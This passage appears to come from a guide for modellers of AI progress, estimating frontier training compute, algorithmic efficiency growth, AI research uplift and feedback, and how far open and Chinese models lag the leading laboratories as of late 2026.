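This is about ten times the estimate for GPT-4. The low ends of both ranges give 0.9 × 10²⁶, and the high ends give 4.3 × 10²⁶. A utilisation of 40% instead of 30% would add a third to any of these. The same chips and days come to about 185 million chip-hours. At a little over $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $390 million, most of what OpenAI spent on final runs in that period.

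### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

OpenAI historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model as for the one before. GPT-5 broke this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found a better use for its chips.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to train models to reason, which made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, pre-training spending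 falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training spending stays at $2 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more good practice problems than OpenAI had, and more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding, so OpenAI had little time and did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

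GPT-5 probably still cost more in total to develop than GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at $5 billion in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. A modeller who judged OpenAI's research effort by its latest final training run would have seen a decline in a year when that spending was projected to nearly double.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. From then on, developers could keep expanding post-training only by making the whole training run bigger.

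### The largest runs since 2025

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's next model, Grok 4, cost around $500 million, slightly more than it expected for GPT-4.5.

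The public evidence on the closed models of 2026 consists of a few partial disclosures and press reports. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. A reply to the post points out that Mythos and Fable, the most capable of these models, could have used more. Even so, some Claude models that were at or near the frontier in 2026 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

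The figures for GPT-6 Astra are less reliable. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 chips in Abilene, Texas, over 90 to 120 days. The article gives no source for the duration and does not name the type of chip. At 30% utilisation, the run would have used 2 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s or 6 to 8 × 10²⁶ on GB200s. Both ranges are consistent with Epoch AI's expectation that GPT-6 would use more than GPT-4.5, but only the GB200 range would be a clear increase. The article also reports that Jensen Huang expects the next model to need 400,000 chips, but it gives no date for that run.

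The starting estimate for the largest training run completed by 1 December 2026 should therefore be a range covering at least 2 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Google or xAI might have completed a larger run without announcing it.

### Why capacity doesn't reveal the largest run

With the 1.74 million H100e it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have done training runs of very different sizes. At 30% utilisation, the possibilities include:

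| Share of the fleet in one run | After 90 days | After 180 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (174,000 H100e) | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 40% (696,000 H100e) | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The largest figure is eight times the smallest, though the fleet is the same. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the true share can be even lower than 10%. Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken less than 4% of its chips for 90 days, or all of them for just over three days.

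A training run's share of a company's chips is also easy to confuse with its share of the company's computing power for the year. Dean estimated that OpenAI used an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024. GPT-4.5 would have used about a quarter of these, but only for four months, so its share of the year's computing power was about 8%. A modeller who took 8% as the run's share of chips would underestimate its size by a factor of three.

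The chips in a large run have to exchange data constantly, so their locations limit how many the run can use. Dean thought OpenAI could not have trained on many more than 100,000 H100s at once in 2024, since it rented the rest from several suppliers in different places. If Astra's 100,000 chips were GB200s, they amounted to 253,000 H100e, or 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The largest well-connected site available to a project is therefore a better cap on its next run than the project's total capacity. Within that cap, the modeller should set the size of the run separately, as the project's choice.

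### OpenAI's R&D compute since 2018

Most of the evidence on allocation covers only two or three years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compiled a longer series for OpenAI, from 2018 to 2025. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so its early spending appears in Form 990s, the tax returns that American non-profits must make public. For later years, the paper uses Epoch AI's estimates, which separate R&D from inference. It assumes that OpenAI spent nothing on inference in 2018 and 2022, which can't be quite right for 2022, when OpenAI was already selling access to its models.

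Whitfill and colleagues then converted dollars into FLOP. A dollar buys half an hour on an H100 that rents for $2 an hour, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 30% utilisation, so $5 billion would buy about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To convert each year's spending, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what those chips cost and how busy they were. They acknowledge the guesswork but expect the overall picture to be roughly accurate.

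On a logarithmic scale the series is close to a straight line, so R&D compute grew at a nearly constant rate. The series is good enough to estimate this rate, because an error of a factor of two in the 2025 value would change the yearly growth factor between 2018 and 2025 by only about 10%. But a simulation that started from the 2025 value would start with the full twofold error. The series also combines experiments and training, so it doesn't show how OpenAI divided its R&D compute between them.

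The paper uses the series for a more ambitious purpose. The time horizons of OpenAI's models also grew at a steady rate over these years, and in the paper's model

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of R&D compute

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. OpenAI's forecasts imply that its compute growth will slow around 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

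Two quantities that both grow steadily will always appear proportional, so the historical trends alone can't show that one drives the other. Whitfill and colleagues looked for evidence in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share methods but differ in training compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports a link between training compute and time horizon, but it doesn't test the other half of the argument, that experiment compute determines how fast methods improve.

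The result also depends on training and experiment compute growing at the same rate. The paper derives the error if they don't, which depends on how R&D compute is divided. If final runs take only 10% of it, the error is large, about 0.8 times the difference between the two growth rates. That difference was probably substantial in 2025, because GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's while OpenAI's R&D spending rose. A modeller can use the series to check that a simulated project's R&D compute grows at a plausible long-run rate, but should not rely on it to predict capability from month to month.

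## How much do better algorithms and AI research assistance add?

A project gets more out of its R&D compute when its methods improve faster and when AI does more of the research. Scenario models represent these effects as algorithmic efficiency and R&D uplift, but nobody can observe either one directly. Outsiders infer efficiency by comparing how much training compute older and newer AI models needed to reach the same performance. They infer uplift from experiments, surveys and companies' reports about their own staff.

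### Equal performance with less compute

Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that reached a benchmark score, and a year later another developer reached the same score with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The later model needed a sixth of the compute, so algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold in that year.

This calculation depends on compute figures that developers rarely publish. An error in the later run's compute throws off the estimated efficiency gain by the same factor, in the opposite direction. If that run used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the estimate, efficiency only doubled. If it used a third of the estimate, efficiency grew 18-fold.

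This does less harm to a model's starting point than it might seem, because effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency. If one is three times too high and the other three times too low, the errors cancel. They don't cancel if the modeller takes the two numbers from different sources. The error also affects forecasts, because it changes how much of past progress the modeller attributes to chips and how much to methods.

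The time between the two models also matters. Over four years, a threefold error changes the yearly growth factor by only about a third, but over a few weeks it can produce absurd results. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would make AI training 240 million times as efficient in a year.

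### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The most widely used estimate is that better algorithms make training language models about three times as efficient each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is a gain of 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). The paper covers only pre-training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared.

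In their 2025 paper on the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues arrived at sixfold. They needed to know how much extra compute helps when methods stay the same, so they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models share a training recipe but differ in size. The paper assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. On the paper's own capability scale, k averaged 0.168 across the three families. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was

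e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weakest part of this estimate is k. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a gain of about 4 times a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20 times, and the paper found no clear reason for the difference. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50 times a year.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, instead measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on the Artificial Analysis index. At each score level, he drew a line through the models that set a new record for least compute. The median line implies that the compute needed falls 16-fold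 a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of each level gives 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and the steepest is based on six models released within seven months. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the sixfold estimate, saw this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. He also suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. Both now think threefold is too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

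Followers can improve faster than the leading project because they can train on a stronger model's answers and already know that the goal is achievable. A simulation should use this catch-up rate only for followers, because the leading project has no stronger model to learn from.

| Source | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64×, recalculated with newer data | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
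| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3× | 2–40× | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 1–50× | Leading models, mostly pre-training |
| Anson Ho's own best guess (2026) | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) | All training, including post-training |
| Scher (2025) | 16–60× | 2–200× (80% interval, around a forecast of 20×) | Catch-up, including post-training |

### Better data and bigger runs

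A tenfold gain every year would mean efficiency grew a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs are not that different. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data. Developers now filter their data heavily and have stronger models write some of it. In an early demonstration, the small model DistilBERT learned from a larger one and retained 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute.

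Some methods also help more in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older type of neural network, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP, they estimated that this and later improvements together raise efficiency more than 20,000-fold, with the switch to transformers accounting for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. But their experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

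If this is right, part of the apparently steady flow of new ideas is the effect of using a few old ones in ever larger training runs. Most scenario models let efficiency and computing power grow separately, so when chip supply halts in the model, efficiency keeps growing as before, although it should probably slow too.

The ECI provides a rough check on recent progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model gains 6.5 ECI points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. At that rate, the frontier's gain of 14 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing 8.6-fold a year. In the 19 months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the largest training runs grew at most fourfold, or 2.4-fold a year, and may not have grown at all. That leaves growth of 3.6-fold to 8.6-fold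 a year to attribute to better methods.

A modeller can therefore reasonably assume that a leading project's efficiency multiplies by 3 to 10 each year. Efficiency can be set to 1 on the simulation's start date, so the modeller only needs to estimate the growth rate.

### What "uplift" can mean

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic put it at more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. This share can approach 100% without making research much faster if people still spend most of their time deciding what to build and checking the results.

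Time saved on a task is a better measure, and controlled experiments can test it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 METR paper by Becker, Rush and colleagues, reports a trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. They were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The models have improved greatly since then. In METR's 2026 pilot study, people with Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Claude Opus 4.6. That study compared two AI assistants, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

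Another measure is output per researcher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code probably overstate the gain, because AI can write long code, or code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Modellers should not take these self-reports at face value, since the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI helped them.

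The most important input for a simulation is the effect of better algorithms and AI research assistance on the pace of overall progress. Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test whether their capability scores would reveal an acceleration. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the tests that had none. In the real data, the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models appeared. AI systems could do little research at that time, so a faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is helping with research.

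Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress of its own models, even though its staff report a fourfold gain in productivity. Both can be true because speeding up some tasks speeds up overall progress by much less.

### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast progress

Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 24 choosing experiments, interpreting results, waiting and attending meetings. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the 16 hours shrink to 4. The same work now takes 28 hours, so the researcher gets 1.43 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the other 24 hours would limit output to 1.67 times the original.

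Research also needs chips for experiments, and making researchers faster doesn't increase the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour contributes to research in proportion to that share, 1.43 times as much labour multiplies total research effort by 1.43^(1/3), or about 1.13. Ho and colleagues attribute about half of the growth in frontier capability to better methods and the rest to more training compute. If methods improve faster in proportion to research effort, overall progress is only about 7% faster.

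| What is measured | Multiple of the pace without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Speed of writing code | 4× |
| Output per researcher | 1.43× |
| Total research effort | 1.13× |
| Pace of overall progress | 1.07× |

This calculation could understate the benefit. Researchers may spend the time they save on other useful work, and AI may help them choose better experiments, which would save computing power. But extra labour may be worth even less than the calculation assumes if every experiment has to wait for chips.

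Anthropic's automation index measures the share of its AI R&D that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic reported that it rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If the index measured researchers' time and the work Claude leads took none of it, researchers would get about 1.35 times as much done (1 ÷ (1 − 0.26)). The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise this work, or larger, because Claude also assists with work it doesn't lead. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the index, so outsiders can't easily check the figure.

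OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI considers coding agents worth chips that could otherwise run experiments, but it doesn't show how much they speed up research. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in autumn 2026, but that doesn't measure the speedup either, because some of those tasks may have mattered little to the next model.

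The cube root of the self-reported gain in output per researcher, as in the example, gives an estimate of R&D uplift. Gains of 1.4 and 2 times become 1.12 and 1.26, and Anthropic's fourfold gain becomes 1.6. A sensible starting range for the uplift to a leading project's research effort is therefore 1.1 to 1.6. The upper end could be somewhat higher on 1 December 2026, because the surveys date from the spring.

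### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Better AI speeds up the research that leads to still better AI, but new ideas also get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. In their model this happens if

return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency > 1

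The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes the return 1. The last term is the 6.5 points from their estimate above, because they treat more efficient methods as equivalent to more training compute. Each additional ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

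The paper then estimates the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's engineers now work four times as fast, each point multiplies their speed by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. This is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's pilot study gives a similar gain of about 8% per point, based on a 1.8-fold speed-up for a difference of 7.5 points.

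Both figures describe how fast people work, but the threshold applies to all research effort, including experiments. If labour counts for a third of that effort, 9% per point becomes about 3%.

The threshold may be lower than 15% if better methods add more than about 7 ECI points a year, the amount implied by efficiency tripling annually. It would fall to about 8% if better methods accounted for all 14 points of the frontier's yearly growth. Ho's estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year would lower it to 7%, but that implies better methods add 15 points a year, more than the whole observed growth. A gain of 3% is well below all of these thresholds, so the feedback was probably not self-sustaining over this period. However, an average over more than a year could hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing.

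They also suggest estimating it from older research, which implies that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If a company spends only a small share of its research budget on running AI researchers, the benefit to its total research effort is small. In Dean's allocation for late 2027, AI researchers use 6% of the leading company's computing power, so one ECI point would add only 1% to 2% to research effort.

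### Does research taste get around the bottleneck?

The AI Futures Project expects any runaway progress to come mainly from better research taste. Automating more coding helps less and less because experiments still need chips. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it makes both chips and people more productive. In the AI Futures Model, taste alone can make each doubling of capability faster than the last if it improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year. Lifland's own estimate, which also accounted for factors outside the model, was 30%.

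Evidence about AI's research taste is mixed. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 did better than human researchers 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations in November, its staff found none of the results useful. Making a good decision within an existing project may be easier than coming up with a worthwhile new project.

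Ramez Naam finds that AI's time horizon on real work is far shorter than the ECI predicts, which suggests weaker feedback from AI capability to AI research. If the gap is growing, as he argues, each additional ECI point adds less to research than benchmark results imply. The argument is weaker where researchers check the output and can discard failures.

Training compute may also limit the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, if computing power stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too, even if algorithms keep improving. Ho considers strong compute bottlenecks likely, but still gives about a 15% chance that efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a single year once AI had automated AI research.

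An acceleration could also be temporary or narrow. If the code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, for example, AI can at most double the code's speed. AI might improve faster at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the results, than at other tasks. In a simulation with separate software and general scores, the software score would then rise faster.

In a note on the paper, METR (2026) says the most uncertain step is how better AI affects the pace of algorithmic progress. METR does not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a criterion for recursive self-improvement that could help settle the question. Over a sequence of systems, each should help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work. Repeating a study like METR's pilot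 with each new model would be a step towards testing this.

Even strong feedback takes time to have an effect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasises the generation time, the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. In a month-by-month simulation, a better model should therefore speed up research only after the company has trained it and staff have started using it, not when researchers discover the method behind it. The paper also finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

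The strength of the feedback makes a large difference even over a single year. If the ECI rises by 14 points, the estimates above imply:

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Research effort after one year, from this effect alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers became 1.4 times as productive over 16 points; labour counts for a third | 0.7% | 1.1× |
| Researchers became 4 times as productive; labour counts for a third | 2.9% | 1.5× |
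| Researchers became 4 times as productive; experiments are no constraint | 9% | 3.4× |

The middle row is already a generous estimate because it is based on Anthropic's full fourfold figure. A modeller could use 0.7% to 3% as the main range and keep 9% as a separate case in which research taste makes up for the shortage of chips.

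## How far behind the leader are open models, Chinese projects and other laboratories?

The further behind its nearest rival is, the longer a leading project can slow down without losing its lead. If the leader stops work for three months to check that a model is safe, it will still be four months ahead of a rival that was seven months behind, but it will have fallen behind a rival that was two months behind. A race simulation therefore needs a starting gap for each follower as well as the leader's level. Open models also matter because anyone can download their parameters (or weights), and nobody can withdraw them afterwards. The best open model therefore sets a minimum for what any government, company or criminal can run.

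### Points behind and months behind

The gap between a leader and a follower can be measured as the difference between their scores on one date, or as the time the follower takes to reach a score that the leader reached earlier. In Epoch AI's dataset from May 2026, the best open model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best closed model on sale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4, so the score gap was 7.8 points.

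To measure the time gap, the modeller finds when a closed model first reached Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so on 18 November 2025, scoring 153.5. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, so it was five months behind.

But Gemini 3 Pro passed 151.6 by almost two points, so this comparison probably makes the lag look too short. The last record holder that Kimi K2.6 beat was GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and came out 8.4 months earlier, but that comparison makes the lag look too long. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to compare smooth trend lines. A straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, which gives a lag of 6.8 months. Depending on the method, the same scores can give a lag of anywhere from 5 to 8.4 months.

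The score gap also jumps whenever the leader releases a model. Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind on the day it came out and 7.8 points behind three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. A model can therefore have a short lag but a large score gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the leader, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

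### Do eight points and four months fit together?

Epoch AI finds that from January to May 2026 the best open model was on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed one (90% interval 7 to 11 points). Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

If the highest score rises 15 points a year, a gap of 8 points corresponds to a lag of 6.4 months, and a lag of four months corresponds to a gap of only 5 points. An 8-point gap would match a four-month lag if the highest score rose 24 points a year, but it rose at a rate of about 14 points a year between GPT-5.2 Pro in December and GPT-5.5 Pro in April.

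Most of the mismatch comes from how Epoch AI decides that an open model has caught up. It recalculates the index many times with resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model can pass this test even if its best estimate is clearly lower. When Epoch AI requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rises to six months, which equals 7.5 points at 15 points a year. A simulation that uses the 8-point gap should therefore use a lag of six to seven months, not four.

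### Why private tests show a larger gap

A May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the lag on each benchmark separately. It set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 passed 4.3 months later. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions the testers do not publish.

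One would expect this pattern if the developers of open models had trained on public test questions or on practice tasks that closely resemble them. The choice of tests can have a similar effect. DeepSeek published results in which its V4 Pro model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro on benchmarks it had fixed in advance and found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

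Other explanations are possible. Testers don't want to send secret questions to a model's developer, so they often run open models through other hosting companies, whose software may make the models perform slightly worse. Private tests may also cover different skills, since all three reasoning benchmarks in the analysis were private. Closed models may also have had an unfair advantage on some private tests, because OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath and the ARC puzzles had passed through developers' servers.

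CAISI's results help to separate these explanations. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own rented chips and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so poor hosting is an unlikely cause. It also used a public and a private test of software engineering:

| Share of tasks or test cases passed | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
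| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |

V4 Pro was 5 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, and 16 behind on PortBench, a private one. The two gaps aren't perfectly comparable, because PortBench asks models to rewrite programs in another language and the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified may squeeze the best scores together. Opus 4.6 also lost ground to GPT-5.5, another closed model, on PortBench, which suggests that part of the difference between the gaps comes from the tests themselves.

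Training for specific tests probably explains a good part of the difference between public and private results, though nobody has measured how much. The private results are more suitable for a simulation in which capability speeds up research, because a laboratory's own problems are not in anyone's training data. A starting lag of six to nine months for the best open model covers the stricter index result and most of the private range. At 14 points a year, that lag equals 7 to 10.5 points.

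### Cyber skills

Open models have narrowed the gap with closed models in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

GLM-5.2's lag depended on task length. On 70 short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

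Both comparisons are with models released before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. No open model had matched those jumps by July, so it was still unknown how long that would take. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on a cyber version of the index. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that the gap had widened again, but it doesn't support simulating a gap that keeps shrinking at the earlier rate.

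### Has China caught up?

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of web-page coding, and that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a 6 to 12 month lag. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, arguing that China had caught up. Only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Counting from the release of the next model above K3, the lag on that index was just over five weeks, the time Fable 5 had been on sale.

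Tests that Moonshot was less likely to have prepared for gave a different result. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3 on a selection of agent benchmarks, and it scored higher than Fable 5. They still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work at the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind overall, with a best guess of six. That estimate fits the evidence better than either extreme. Kimi K3 caught up on some public tests, but its lag in general capability was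 probably at the short end of the earlier range.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing over the long run. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models caught up with the first leading model of each era twice as fast as in the era before. Catching up took 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents. The 17-benchmark analysis, however, found that the gap had grown since DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. The faster catch-up that Cloutier and colleagues report is based on only three eras and depends on which model starts each one. Starting the era of agents with GPT-5.2 instead of Claude Opus 4.5 raises the 4.8 months to six. The safer default is to assume that the lag is constant on average but shrinks and grows with each release.

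### Closed Chinese models and the American laboratories

Open models and Chinese models lag the leader by nearly the same amount, because the best open models are Chinese and closed Chinese models have not outperformed them. The table uses Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 and converts points into months at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best public model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
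| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (open) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba (closed) | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 150.2 | 9.2 | 7.9 |

Alibaba's closed model came out on the same day as the open model Kimi K2.6 and scored 1.4 points lower. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it gives modellers no reason to assume that Chinese companies' closed models are much better than their open ones.

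The order of the American companies changes often. Gemini 3.1 Pro held the highest score for two weeks in February and March, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4. By September, Anthropic had moved from third place to second, 2 points behind OpenAI. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI or Anthropic has released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025, and that the frontier rises about 2 points in that time, so a single release can erase a 2-point lead.

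A simulation starting on 1 December 2026 could reasonably place OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within three months of each other and draw their order at random in each run. Meta's single result suggests a lag of two to five months. The evidence for SpaceXAI is older still, from July 2025, when Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 had in April.

### Gaps between models that nobody has released

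All of these figures compare public models, but a race depends on the best systems that each project has. To estimate the private gap, a modeller has to add the leader's release lag and subtract the follower's:

private gap = public gap + leader's release lag − follower's release lag

If a Chinese project's public models are seven months behind the leader's, and the leader holds models back for four months before release while the Chinese project holds them back for one, the private gap is ten months. The Chinese project's delay before release is the least certain of these numbers, because Chinese developers disclose little about internal use. Even their release dates can be ambiguous. For example, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of testing with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

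The release lag can also change a ranking. Anthropic was in third place in May 2026, but its staff already had Mythos Preview in February, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Mythos Preview would probably have scored about 160, level with GPT-5.5 Pro. Longer safety delays at the leading companies also make open models seem to catch up, even if they are not improving any faster.

### Copying and theft

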